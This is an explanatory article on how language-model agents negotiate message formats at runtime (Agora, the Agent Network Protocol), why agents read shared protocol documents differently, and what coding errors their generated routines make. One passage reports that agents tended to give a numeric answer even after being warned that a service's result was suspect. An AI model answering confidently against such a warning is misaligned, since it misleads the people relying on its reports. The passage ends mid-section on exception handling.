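# Failure modes of message formats that language-model agents negotiate at runtime

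## How do language-model agents agree on a message format at runtime?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to decide what to do next and to call tools such as a database or a booking system. When two agents work together, they have to exchange data, and both need to know what a message looks like and what its parts mean. Usually, engineers have written a specification in advance, and programmers on each side have written code to match it. Language models make another approach possible because they can discuss a format in ordinary language and write the code that handles it. A negotiated format is a message format that two agents agree on while running.

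Fixed message formats for software agents are older than language models. In the 1990s, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) gave agents a set of standard message types such as "ask" and "tell". Two of the best-known current protocols are also fixed. Applications built on language models use Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) to find and call outside tools and data sources. Agents use Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) to publish descriptions of their skills and send each other tasks. Developers can define many different schemas (machine-checkable descriptions of a message's fields and their types) within either protocol, but they do so before the agents start exchanging messages.

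The idea of having agents work out the format themselves comes from Agora, a design that Marro, La Malfa and colleagues built and tested at Oxford and described in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (2024). They start from a trade-off between versatility (carrying many kinds of message), efficiency (costing little to run) and portability (taking little work to support). A standard banking interface is efficient, and any bank's programmers can implement it, but it carries only banking data. Plain language can carry anything and needs no programming, but every message requires a paid model call, and the wording may be ambiguous.

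In Agora, agents choose a method based on how often a type of message comes up. They use existing protocols with human-written code for very common messages, plain language for rare ones, and negotiated formats and routines for those in between. A routine is ordinary code, usually written by a language model, that sends or reads messages in a format without calling the model.

### The weather example

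Marro and colleagues explain the process with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice runs on the model Llama-3-405B. It manages bookings for a guided-tour service in London and has to warn customers when heavy rain is likely on the day of their tour. Bob runs on GPT-4o and supplies weather forecasts. Each agent is the other's counterpart, which means the other agent in an exchange. A counterpart often has a different owner and runs on a different model.

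Alice and Bob first communicate in English. Alice's model writes a question asking for the forecast for London on 27 September 2024. Bob's model turns the question into a database query, then replies that it will be rainy and 11 degrees Celsius, with 12 mm of precipitation. Alice needs the same three values for every tour date, and each request requires calls to both models. These calls eventually make up most of the cost. Alice checks whether Bob already supports a suitable format, finds none, and opens a negotiation.

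In the short published transcript, Alice describes the service it wants and specifies that the format should be simple and unambiguous, that the agents need not handle delivery, and that the code on each side will take in a string of text and return a string. It proposes JSON, a common text notation for named fields and their values, with two fields in the request and three in the reply. Bob accepts the outline and adds the types, units, allowed values and an example. Alice agrees, and neither agent asks the other what a field means.

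What they end up with is a protocol document, the plain-text description of a negotiated format that both agents keep and refer to. It is Bob's draft almost word for word, with a name ("Weather Forecast Query Protocol") and a one-sentence description on top. These are its fields:

| Field | Message | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `date` | Alice's request | string, in the form YYYY-MM-DD | the day of the forecast |
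| `location` | Alice's request | string | the place of the forecast |
| `temperature` | Bob's reply | number | predicted temperature in °C |
| `precipitation` | Bob's reply | number | predicted precipitation in mm |
| `weatherCondition` | Bob's reply | string | one of "sunny", "cloudy", "rainy", "snowy" |

The document ends with an example request for New York on 1 October 2023 and a reply of 22.5 degrees, 5.0 mm and "cloudy". It contains nothing else and leaves some details unspecified, such as exactly how to name a place.

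Alice and Bob then each write a routine for their own side, without showing it to the other. After that, Alice's code builds the request, and Bob's code looks up the forecast and fills in the reply, without calling either model.

Negotiating the format and writing both routines cost $0.043 in model calls. Each exchange in plain language cost $0.020 on average, so the format pays for itself by the third use.

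An agent does not have to write a routine. If Bob only occasionally gets a certain kind of request, it can keep the protocol document and have its model use it to interpret each message, while Alice, who sends such requests all day, uses code. Alice cannot tell whether Bob is using a routine or its model. Agents can also fall back on plain language when a routine fails.

### The envelope around each message

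The weather format covers only the content of a message. Bob also needs to know which format Alice is using, since it may have agreed on dozens with different agents. Agora handles this with a small, fixed JSON wrapper, which the agents send over HTTPS. The wrapper and the use of HTTPS are set in advance, but agents can negotiate everything inside the message body.

A request has three fields. `protocolHash` identifies the protocol document by its hash, a short string that a standard algorithm (SHA-1 here) computes from the text. `protocolSources` lists addresses from which the receiver can download the document. `body` holds the message itself as a string. Following the specification, Alice's request for the London forecast would look like this:

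```
{
  "protocolHash": "(hash of the weather document)",
  "protocolSources": ["(address of a copy)"],
  "body": "{\"date\": \"2024-09-27\", \"location\": \"London, UK\"}"
}
```

When the agents use plain language, the hash is null and the list of sources is empty.

When Bob receives a request, it looks for the hash among the documents it already has. If it doesn't have the document, it downloads a copy, checks that the copy's hash matches, and stores it. The hash removes the need for a central office to name formats. It also guarantees that both agents hold the same text, because changing even one character changes the hash, but it can't guarantee that they interpret the text the same way.

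Bob can reply in three ways:

- If it cannot use the format, it sends a single field, `status`, with the value "rejected".
- If it has handled the request, it sends the status "success" and a body, which for the weather format contains the temperature, precipitation and condition.
- If something went wrong that the protocol document does not cover, such as Bob's model failing to start, it sends the status "failure" and a body.

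If the document covers an error, the reply is still labelled "success" and has the error message in its body, so the label describes how the request was handled, not whether Alice got a forecast.

Two other features let formats spread beyond the pair that negotiated them. An agent can publish a list of the hashes it supports, so a newcomer can look for a match before proposing anything. Agents can also pass documents on to others. If Bob goes offline, Alice can send the weather document to another forecasting agent that took no part in the original conversation and may use a different model and database.

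### The demonstration with 100 agents

Marro and colleagues also ran Agora on a larger network, with 85 assistant agents that made requests and 15 server agents that offered services such as hotel rooms, taxis and food delivery. Of the 100 agents, 38 ran on GPT-4o, 32 on Llama-3-405B and 30 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some servers had to consult others. For instance, a restaurant agent asked a delivery agent for a driver, and the delivery agent asked a traffic agent about the roads. Each agent knew which others it could contact but not what message format they expected.

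The team generated 1,000 random queries, with a few assistants sending a large share. The agents used simple counts of exchanges to determine when to stop using plain language. After three exchanges with the same server about the same type of task, an assistant looked for an existing protocol document, either at the server or in one of three shared databases. If it found nothing suitable, it continued in plain language, and after five exchanges it opened a negotiation. A server could also request a negotiation after handling ten plain-language exchanges, with any assistants, since its last one.

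In the main result, the Agora network spent $7.67 on model calls, while a network that used plain language for everything spent $36.23 on the same number of queries. Plain-language messages still accounted for 54% of Agora's spending, probably because many assistants sent too few queries to reach the thresholds. Checking whether existing formats were suitable accounted for 22%, writing routines for 17%, and negotiation for 6%.

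This last figure comes from Marro and colleagues, who compared Agora only with plain language. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) compares it with fixed protocols such as MCP, where agents negotiate no schemas, and states that negotiating schemas at runtime adds significant delay and token use (tokens being the units of text that model providers bill for) and severely reduces efficiency. Both findings can hold, because a negotiated format can easily cost less than conversation but more than an existing standard.

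Eight of the 1,000 queries failed. Marro and colleagues attribute all eight to Google's Gemini service not responding, and they saw the same server errors at roughly the same rate in the plain-language network. They conclude that the failures were unrelated to Agora, which seems right.

Marro and colleagues did not measure whether the agents understood each other correctly, so the 0.8% figure is not a failure rate for negotiated formats. They report costs, the number of model calls and the outages, but no comparison of the replies with the right answers. Each assistant had to return its result in a given schema, which might have exposed a reply with the wrong shape but would not have exposed a wrong value. If a weather routine had put degrees Fahrenheit into the temperature field, for example, the reply would still have contained a number where the schema required one.

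Errors also had few chances to surface in this set-up. Every task took a single round of communication. Some of the databases held dummy data, and some of the tools were stand-ins. The taxi tool, for example, simulated a booking without sending a taxi, so no failed pick-up would have revealed a misread address.

Before the main run, the team tried out the three models informally and found that all three could negotiate formats and write code for them. GPT-4o was the most robust and Gemini the least, mostly because Gemini's service was unreliable, so the team gave GPT-4o nine of the 15 server roles. The paper doesn't report how many negotiations broke down or how many routines didn't work. The demonstration is therefore direct evidence that models from 2024 could negotiate formats, use them and save money by doing so, but it has no data on how often they got the meaning right. Marro and colleagues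 argue that structured messages are less ambiguous than natural language and that routines leave less room for error. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

### The variant in the Agent Network Protocol

The other well-developed version of the idea is part of the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), an open-source project that aims to let agents find, identify and talk to each other across the internet. *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (Chang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a "meta-protocol" layer, a protocol for negotiating other protocols, and cites Agora for combining negotiation with code generation.

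Agent A starts by describing in natural language what it needs, what it will send and what it expects back, and suggests one or more protocols. Agent B compares this request with its own abilities and can accept, refuse or make a counterproposal. The two continue until they agree or give up. Once they agree, each agent has a model generate the code for the format and deploys it.

The two agents then agree on test data and use it to debug the format and the generated code together, a step that the Agora specification lacks. They start exchanging real messages only after this debugging. If either side's requirements change later, they repeat the whole process.

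Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this process takes time and depends on how well the models write code. Agents are therefore supposed to save and share the results of a negotiation, so that others can adopt the finished format or use it as an opening proposal. Chang and colleagues leave open how to reward agents for sharing and how a network should settle on one format among several.

The white paper is a design document and reports no experiments. Joint testing should catch some of the errors that Agora's process would miss, but Chang and colleagues describe it in only one sentence and do not say what the test data should cover or which agent decides whether a test has passed.

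### Who uses negotiated formats in 2026

Hardly any language-model agents agree on a message format at runtime, as far as public sources show. Sander and colleagues classified nine actively maintained open-source protocols with working implementations, which they selected largely in mid-2025. Only Agora and ANP let agents negotiate schemas at runtime, and the survey describes Agora as not production ready.

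The state of Agora's software fits that description. In June 2026, the *agora-protocol* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, still carried an "Open Beta" notice for Agora's library, with a warning of breaking changes between versions. The current version was 0.2.0, released on 3 January 2025 according to piwheels' *agora-protocol* page. The *agora-protocol* page on DepScope, a service that collects data on software packages, showed two downloads a week in April 2026. That is very few, though download counts miss private copies and independent implementations.

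ANP has attracted more interest. SourcePulse's *AgentNetworkProtocol* page listed 1,160 GitHub stars for the project in May 2026. Stars are more like bookmarks than installations, and people may have starred the project for its identity or discovery features, which work without negotiating formats. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2025), from the ANP community, China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom and Huawei, also submitted an ANP-based draft, *Framework for AI Agent Networks*, to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards. The draft was due to expire in April 2026, and such drafts are working documents rather than deployed systems.

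The wider standards discussion is mostly about topics other than message formats that agents negotiate for themselves. In July 2026 the IETF held a session in Vienna on whether to start a working group for agent communication, and a show of hands went 154 to 51 in favour. The minutes (IETF, 2026) record a long debate about sessions, context and trust, with frequent reference to MCP and A2A, both now hosted by the Linux Foundation, but no discussion of formats negotiated by agents.

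New proposals still include negotiation at runtime. The draft *AGTP* (2026), also filed with the IETF, fixes eighteen basic methods and has an agent and a server negotiate any others in a single round trip. The research protocol *LDP* (2026) lets agents negotiate the mode for sending content and fall back when that fails. Neither proposal shows that people are using negotiated formats today.

One reason for the continuing interest may be that fixed protocols do little to ensure that agents agree on what messages mean. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues compared 18 agent protocols in *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) and found that most support delivering and structuring messages well but offer little help with clarifying what a message means or checking that both sides understand it the same way. They rate Agora among the few that explicitly support this. However, their ratings rest mainly on specifications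 and stated design goals, so they don't show how well agents using Agora do this in practice.

### Where failure can enter

Alice and Bob's arrangement can fail in four ways. First, both agents hold the same protocol document, but two different models read it, and they may make different assumptions about what it leaves unspecified. Second, each agent writes its routine alone, and the routine can deviate from the document even if the agent interpreted it correctly. Third, Bob may switch to a new database or rewrite its routine months later, while Alice's code stays the same. Fourth, the counterpart may have a different goal. Alice and Bob were both trying to get the forecasts delivered, but an agent that accepts proposals from strangers will eventually negotiate with one that is trying to do something else.

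## Why do two agents read the same protocol document differently?

Alice and Bob hold the same protocol document but can behave in incompatible ways without violating it, because it has no rule for some cases and allows several behaviours in others. Each agent's model then has to choose on its own, usually while it writes a routine, and the messages don't show the other agent which choice it made.

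### Gaps and forks

*Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (Dang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses state machines to define the problem. A state machine describes a program that is always in one of a limited number of states, such as "connected" or "waiting for a reply", and moves to another state when a message arrives. A protocol is several such machines, one for each participant, exchanging messages.

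Suppose a participant is in state *s* and receives message *m*. The document allows some set of next states, written Δ(*s*, *m*). The size of this set shows how well the document covers the case:

- If the set has one element, the case is well specified. Every correct implementation ends up in the same state.
- If the set is empty, the case is a gap. The message is valid and can arrive in this state, but the document gives no rule for it.
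- If the set has two or more elements, the case is a fork. The document covers the message but allows incompatible behaviours.

Writers repair a gap by adding a rule. They repair a fork by tightening a rule until it allows only one behaviour, or by having the participants agree on the choice in their messages. Even if every sentence of a document with gaps and forks is correct, two programmers can follow it faithfully and write programs that clash, though neither program has a bug.

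Gaps and forks can occur in four components of a protocol:

- The trigger is the combination of state and message that sets off a step. It is unclear if readers can't tell whether a rule applies. In the weather format, a request for a date in the past might or might not count as a valid request.
- The effect is what the step produces, including the next state and any reply. Most of the weather format's problems are here.
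- Ordering concerns which of several steps comes first and whether they may overlap. If Alice asks about two days at once, the replies contain no dates to tell them apart. HTTPS happens to solve this by pairing each reply with its request.
- Eventuality concerns whether something must happen at some point. The weather document sets no time within which Bob has to answer, so Alice has to decide how long to wait.

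Some gaps and forks are harmless. Dang and colleagues disregard cases that no actual exchange can reach and cases in which all the permitted behaviours look the same from outside.

### What the weather document leaves open

Alice asked for a "simple and unambiguous" format and used the same words to describe Bob's draft when accepting it. The document is short enough to check by hand, and it is direct evidence because two agents negotiated it.

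Bob's routine looks up a forecast and keeps no memory of the request, so its next state is always the same. Only its reply can vary, and Dang and colleagues count the reply as part of the effect. We therefore adjust the definition slightly and ask how many different replies the document allows for a given request.

The protocol document doesn't specify how to reply when Bob's database doesn't contain the requested place. All three reply fields describe a forecast, and none is for errors. Bob's routine might return an error message in its own wording, fill the fields with nulls, or pick the nearest place name it recognises. Agora's "failure" status could partly solve this, but the routines only take in and return strings, so they have no agreed way to set it. The specification also doesn't define the contents of a "failure" reply's body. Alice's routine may therefore receive a sentence when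 it expects a number called `precipitation`.

Agents can interpret the condition field differently because the document has no rule for choosing one word for a day with mixed weather. The sample reply combines 5.0 mm of precipitation with the condition "cloudy", perhaps because most of the day is cloudy and the rain falls in a single shower.

This affects Alice's warnings of heavy rain. A model could reasonably write her routine to send a warning when the condition is "rainy", or when precipitation exceeds, say, 4 mm, whatever the condition. Given the sample reply, the first version sends no warning and the second sends one. Given the forecast Alice originally received for London, 12 mm and "rainy", both send a warning, so a trial run with that forecast wouldn't reveal the difference. The document also doesn't define how much rain is heavy.

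The date has a fixed form but no time zone. A forecast for 1 October in New York could cover the local day or the day in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is four hours ahead at that time of year. Rain at nine in the evening on 1 October, local time, would count towards 2 October in UTC. In London the two days differ by an hour in summer and coincide in winter. Since few guided tours start after midnight, Alice might use the format there for years without noticing the ambiguity, but an agent that adopted the document for tours in New York would have more trouble.

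"Predicted temperature for that day" could mean the average, the maximum or the temperature at noon. Alice's rain warnings don't depend on temperature, so interpreting the phrase differently has no visible effect until another agent uses the number, perhaps to cancel tours in hot weather.

The document allows any string as the location. Alice sends "London, UK", but the document's example is "New York", which suggests that a city name is enough. If another agent sends only "London", Bob's database may match it to London in Ontario. The reply doesn't repeat the place name, so the requester receives three plausible values for the wrong city. This would be a silent failure, an exchange that reports success although the two sides understood different things.

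An extra sentence or two would repair each of these problems. But neither agent tried the draft on an awkward request.

### Seven readings of a checksum

People also differ in how they read protocol documents written by other people. *Semi-Automated Protocol Disambiguation and Code Generation* (Yen, Lévai et al., 2020) examined 39 graduate students' implementations of the Internet Control Message Protocol (ICMP), which computers use to report network errors and to check whether another machine responds. The ICMP specification dates from 1981 and is fairly simple. Of the 39 programs, 24 answered a standard Linux test message correctly, one didn't compile, and the other 14 contained errors.

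One sentence in the specification defines the checksum, a number computed from a message so that the receiver can detect damage. The sentence gives the point where the computation starts but not where it ends. The students came up with seven different ranges. Some covered only part of the header, and others added a fixed number of bytes. Several students also put bytes in the wrong order, which is an ordinary programming mistake rather than a result of the ambiguity.

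Yen and colleagues then built SAGE, a program that translates each sentence of a specification into logical form. If several forms or none remain after SAGE rules out the implausible ones, a person must rewrite the sentence. SAGE also generates code from the sentences and tests it, which can expose missing details. Among 87 sentences and fragments in the ICMP specification, it found five ambiguous ones and six underspecified ones. The six were variants of one sentence, which allows an identifier to be zero without specifying whether the sender or the receiver may set it to zero. After the team fixed these sentences, SAGE generated code that worked with Linux.

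SAGE predates today's language models and relies on a grammar with hand-written entries for networking terms. It works best on problems in the wording of a particular sentence, and is less suited to missing rules, such as how the weather format should treat unknown places, because there is no sentence to translate.

### SpecLens and the 5G standards

Dang and colleagues built SpecLens to find missing rules as well as loose ones. They tested it on the standards for 5G mobile networks, where equipment from different manufacturers has to work together. These standards define each message's format in a formal notation and explain in English what a device should do with the message. The notation permits far more combinations of fields than the English text can cover. The weather document has the same structure on a tiny scale, with a field that accepts any string and one line of explanation.

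SpecLens examines one procedure at a time, such as setting up or releasing a connection. It first collects the relevant passages of the standard. A language model then searches them in two passes, one for unclear triggers and effects and one for unclear ordering and eventuality. The model classifies each candidate ambiguity as a gap or a fork, lists two to four behaviours that the text would permit, and writes out the relevant fragment of the state machine. Ordinary code then compares these behaviours and drops the candidate if they look the same from outside. For each remaining candidate, SpecLens designs a test that two real implementations can run. It repeats the search until two runs in a row produce at least 80% duplicates.

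The team applied SpecLens to 36 procedures in six 5G protocols, using GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They then checked the 197 findings from GPT-5.4-mini. For 40 of them, the code of two independent open-source systems, OpenAirInterface and srsRAN, showed that the systems handled the case differently. Two experts compared the other 157 with the standards, and both accepted 145. In total, 185 of the 197 findings (94%) had the support of either the code or both experts. The 145 that both experts accepted break down as follows:

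| What is unclear | Forks | Gaps | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect of a step | 71 | 24 | 95 |
| What triggers a step | 15 | 13 | 28 |
| The order of steps | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| Whether a step must happen | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| All findings | 105 | 40 | 145 |

Forks outnumber gaps by more than two to one, even though SpecLens labels doubtful cases as gaps. Effects account for about two thirds of the total. The usual problem in these standards is a rule that requires a device to accept a message but does not specify the result precisely enough.

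The team then tested findings from all three models on the two systems, which behaved differently in 60 cases. In 32 of them the systems took conflicting actions, such as one accepting a message that the other rejected. In 16 they ended up in different internal states, which became visible only during a later operation, and in 12 they sent different notifications. This count of confirmed problems doesn't show how often 5G equipment fails in normal use.

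In one case, the core network sends a base station a command to release some of a phone's data sessions. The command lists the sessions by number, and the standard has no rule for a number whose session is no longer active, though such numbers are routine in a live network. When an otherwise valid command includes one, OpenAirInterface skips it and releases the other sessions on the list, so the phone stays connected. srsRAN rejects the entire command and disconnects the phone, ending all its sessions.

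In that case somebody would at least notice the disconnected phone. Another of the 60 is closer to the weather format's problems. A request sets up two data flows with the same identifier but different quality-of-service requirements. OpenAirInterface uses the first description, srsRAN uses the last, and both reply that the request succeeded, so the core network and its operator get no sign that the two systems treated the request differently.

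Older protocols can have such problems too. The team tried SpecLens on the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into network addresses and is decades older than 5G. One valid but unusual query produced four incompatible outcomes on five DNS servers: three kinds of error and one normal answer. In another test, an update containing three changes raised a version number by one on two servers and by three on another. The rules require the number to go up but don't fix the amount.

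A gap in one document isn't always a gap in the whole protocol. The rules of DNS are spread over many documents, so the team had to check that none of the others covered the case. The same caution applies to Agora, where the wrapper supplies some rules that a protocol document lacks.

### Do stronger models solve the problem?

SpecLens ran small models through a fixed sequence of steps. A frontier model might find the gaps and forks without those steps. Dang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They gave each model the complete specifications and a short definition of underspecification, but prescribed no method and allowed it to write scripts.

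The two models produced 530 findings, of which 244 (46%) were genuine. In another 185, the models mistook freedom that the standard deliberately grants for an omission. In one case, a model reported a decision as underspecified while quoting the clause that leaves it to the network operator. The remaining findings mostly concerned malformed messages, matters that another document covers, or editorial slips.

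The frontier models also missed some of what SpecLens found. The team checked their output for 36 SpecLens findings from four procedures. Only 14 appeared in full in either model's output, and both models missed five entirely.

These results show that a strong model with a simple prompt is an unreliable judge of what a specification leaves open, but not that strong models can't do the job. The prompt lacked SpecLens's detailed criteria, and a second pass to remove deliberate freedoms might have raised the 46% considerably. Running the same two models inside SpecLens would have separated the effect of the model from that of the procedure. The study's closest comparison is within the GPT-5.4 family. Between 50% and 60% of the smallest model's findings with SpecLens involved several steps of a protocol, compared with about 30% of the largest model's findings with the simple prompt. So the procedure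 seems to help with cases that develop over time, at least for these models.

The small models also differed in what they noticed. Only 5% to 17% of the gaps appeared in all three models' output, depending on how strict the matching was. If Alice and Bob each check a draft before accepting it, they may well find different problems, which is a reason to have both check.

Noticing an ambiguity is also different from interpreting it the same way as another agent. Two agents could overlook the missing time zone and still both choose the local day. Measuring how often that happens requires comparing what different models do with the same text.

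### How much do models' readings vary?

*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison. It had a model rewrite each of 1,304 short programming tasks in four ambiguous versions, and people checked all the versions of 328 tasks. One version asks for a function that removes "duplicate occurrences" from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 2, 3, one program might return 1, 2, 3, while another might remove every number that appears more than once and return 1, 3.

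Several models then wrote code for each version of the descriptions, and their programs were compared in pairs. A pair conflicted if the two programs gave different results on at least one test. On one set of 164 tasks, 51% of pairs from different models conflicted with the original descriptions and 57% with the ambiguous ones. The increase is small because the models already disagreed so often. The measure also counts ordinary coding errors, so 57% isn't the rate at which models misunderstand each other.

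Two agents that run on the same model can still write incompatible routines. On another set of 164 tasks, ambiguity raised how often GPT-4's programs conflicted with each other from 14% to 28%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 7% to 17%. The models in this study came out between March 2023 and January 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent.

Evidence from newer models is more encouraging about gaps and less so about forks. In *Measuring What a Specification Determines*, Grynets, Kostetskyi and Lyashkevych (2026) asked models to convert Oracle database code to PostgreSQL. Their pilot used Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the main experiment, a panel of three models converted 75 pieces of code, first without a specification and then with a detailed one. The specification barely changed how often the models made the same decisions, from 83.1% without it to 83.8% with it. They agreed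 because they shared conventions.

If this holds for message formats, many gaps will do no harm because both models will fill them in the same way. But one rule in the specification gave the models several options, and agreement on that decision fell from 89% without the specification to 52% with it. The size of the drop is uncertain because it involves a single rule and results varied considerably between identical runs. It still suggests that listing several acceptable behaviours can be worse than leaving the matter out, since the list gives models a reason to depart from the convention they share.

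Models can also respond differently to a clear rule. Grynets and colleagues placed the same rule in different parts of a document and measured how often two models followed it. One model followed it 47% of the time when it was in a closing paragraph and 78% when it was in the main table. The other followed it less than 10% of the time wherever it was placed. An agent therefore can't assume that its counterpart will follow a rule just because they both have the same document.

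*RFCLLM* (Chen, Goldwasser and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) also found that how a protocol is presented affects how well models understand it. The study asked eight models questions about 16 internet protocols, such as which state follows when a given message arrives. The models did substantially better with a table of states and transitions than with the relevant passages of the original standards.

Some of those passages require knowledge that the document doesn't provide. In one protocol, a computer must answer a certain message with "the same parameters" it sent earlier. Two of those parameters are security tags that swap roles depending on the direction of the message, so a reader who takes the phrase literally uses the wrong tag. An attacker can then inject forged messages and take over the connection.

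Models can agree and still be wrong. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had coding agents write a missile-defence program from a specification that researchers first used in a 1986 experiment with human programmers. They then ran the 48 programs that had passed an initial screening, giving them a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the errors had been independent. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

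If the tour company wanted the temperature at the time of the tour but Alice and Bob both take it to be the daily maximum, their routines will still work together. Neither agent's messages would reveal the shared misreading.

### How far does this apply to documents that agents write?

The studies of the 5G, DNS, ICMP and missile-defence specifications all used documents written by people, so none tested a format that two agents had negotiated. The weather document shows that agents can leave gaps and forks in a format they both call unambiguous, but it is a single example from models released in 2024. No one has measured how often such problems occur in negotiated formats. SpecLens's 94% is the share of its reported problems that were real, so it doesn't measure how common problems are, even in the standards it checked.

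A negotiated format should cause fewer problems than a 5G standard, which runs to hundreds of pages and requires a device to keep track of connections while messages arrive out of order. The weather format has one request and one reply, with nothing to remember between them, so most chances for triggers, ordering or eventuality to be unclear are gone. A list of fields with types and units is also closer to the tables that helped the models in the study by Chen and colleagues than to pages of prose.

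Effects are the exception. They were the largest group in the 5G standards, and they remain even in the simplest format because every reply has to mean something. The cause that Dang and colleagues identify also remains, since a type such as "string" or "number" allows far more values than the document explains. Engineers give human standards some protection against this by reviewing drafts, building trial versions, meeting to test them against each other, and publishing corrections for years afterwards. Negotiated formats lack that protection, and Alice and Bob's document had only two readers, both of whom had just helped to write it.

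Writing more may not help. *Specification Portability Across LLM Development Agents* (2026) is closer to Alice and Bob's situation because coding agents wrote the specifications and other agents implemented them. The agent Kiro wrote about 1,597 lines and Gemini about 193, but the longer specifications did not reliably lead to better programs. When Gemini rewrote one of Kiro's specifications in the form it preferred, the results changed substantially. Agora makes such rewriting awkward because any change to the shared text creates a new document, and an agent that works from a private paraphrase can no longer be sure that both sides are reading the same words. An agent can also ask its counterpart, and *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) found that agents resolved ambiguities more accurately with a schema than through ad-hoc negotiation.

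The shared conventions that Grynets and colleagues observed will probably fill some gaps in negotiated formats too. Two current models may well agree that a forecast for London means London in England. But conventions can't fill every gap, because Bob's replies also depend on Bob's database. If the database stores daily maximum temperatures, a routine that copies them into the `temperature` field follows the document. If Bob later goes offline and Alice turns to a service that stores daily averages, a routine that copies those averages into the field also follows the document. Alice's model has no access to either database, so it couldn't determine which number it is getting even if it read the document perfectly.

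## What errors do models make when they turn a protocol document into code?

Even when a protocol document leaves nothing open, one agent's routine can depart from it. Suppose Alice and Bob add a rule to the weather document: Bob omits `precipitation` when its database has no figure for that day, and Alice must then treat the amount of rain as unknown. Alice's model writes this function to decide whether to warn customers of heavy rain, which the tour company defines as more than 10 mm:

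```python
def heavy_rain(reply):
    forecast = json.loads(reply)
    rain = forecast.get("precipitation", 0)
    return rain > 10
```

The function turns Bob's text into named fields and looks up the precipitation, using 0 if the field is missing. For the London forecast of 12 mm, it returns true and Alice sends a warning. If Bob has no figure and replies only with 11 degrees and "rainy", the function treats the unknown amount as no rain and returns false, so nobody on the tour gets a warning.

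Nothing crashes, and both agents record a successful exchange. Two extra lines before the lookup would follow the document:

```python
    if "precipitation" not in forecast:
        raise ValueError("precipitation unknown")
```

Small details determine whether anyone notices such a bug. If Bob sent the field with the value null, the original function would stop with an error, because Python can't compare null with 10. But a common shorthand for avoiding that error, `forecast.get("precipitation") or 0`, also turns null into 0.

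### What changes when a routine replaces the model

While Alice and Bob still communicated in English, Alice's model read every reply. A model that reads "11 degrees and rainy, no precipitation figure available" might well ask Bob for more detail or warn the customers just in case. The routine ignores the word "rainy" because it has no code for that field, and it handles every missing figure the same way, no matter how many came before.

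This uniformity also makes mistakes easier to correct. A routine makes the same mistake every time, so one correction removes it permanently, whereas a model may interpret the same reply differently on different days.

Models also miss errors in the messages they read. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) measured cases in which a real online service reported success in a well-formed reply that contained the wrong number. Agents tended to answer with a number even after a warning that the result was suspect. A short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%. Alice's model might also need a prompt that explicitly allows it to treat the rain as unknown. An agent that replaces the model with a routine mainly loses the chance to notice a message that looks odd, such as an apology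 where a number should be. Both the model and the routine could miss a wrong number that looks plausible.

Agora's fallback to plain language would bring the model back to handle unusual messages, but only if the routine fails. Alice's function returns an answer even when the figure is missing, so the fallback never starts. The corrected version raises an error, and Alice can then ask Bob in English. A routine that stops too often may therefore be safer than one that always returns something.

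### A catalogue of coding errors

No one seems to have published a count of errors in routines that models wrote from negotiated formats. The evidence for the mechanisms below comes from other kinds of code, and the weather examples are hypothetical.

Silent default values, as in Alice's function, can also hide a mismatch between field names. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a case from an agent system in daily use. A program read the code for its automatic checks from one field of a configuration file, but 67 checks had their code in a field with a different name. For those checks, the program ran empty code, so they passed without checking anything. This went on for months, until someone deliberately broke what a new check was supposed to protect and the check still passed.

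Type coercion means converting a value from one type to another, such as text to a number. Alice's routine might convert precipitation to a whole number, which in Python turns 0.8 mm into 0. If Bob's database returns its figures as text and Alice's threshold is also text, Python compares the two character by character and treats "9.0" as greater than "10.0". Type errors may be among the less common problems. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) sorted 333 faulty programs written by three early models into ten bug patterns, and passing the wrong type of input to a function was the rarest.

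Unit mistakes are harder to detect because the value still has the right type. If Bob's database stores rainfall in centimetres, the protocol expects millimetres, and the routine copies the figure unchanged, 12 mm arrives as 1.2 and still passes a schema check.

Models sometimes write code that works only for the example they were given. In one case from the 2024 study, the model Codex had to write code that returns each corner of a polygon together with its two neighbours. The prompt's example had four corners, and Codex wrote code for exactly four, so the code failed on polygons with any other number. Bob's model might similarly build New York's time zone into the routine, because the weather document's only example is for New York. Newer models also hard-code values that should vary. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) includes a patch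 with a fixed directory layout that ignored the conventions of different operating systems.

A routine with a missing error branch has no code for a reply the document allows. Suppose the document specifies an `error` field for unknown places. Agora would still label such a reply "success", and Alice's function would find no `precipitation` field and return false. Overlooked cases were the second most common pattern in the 2024 study, at about 15% of the faulty programs.

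An agent that reviews its own routine may be especially likely to miss incomplete handling of inputs, such as a missing branch for a supported variant. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compared the bugs that coding agents reported in 20 software projects with 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed. Incomplete handling of inputs made up 18% of the maintainers' fixes but only 8% of the agents' findings. The agents were more likely to report wrong arithmetic and comparisons.

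The last mechanism involves exceptions, the error signals that stop a program unless some part of it catches them. A routine can catch an exception and throw it away:

```python
    try:
        rain = float(forecast["precipitation"])
    except Exception:
        rain = 0
```

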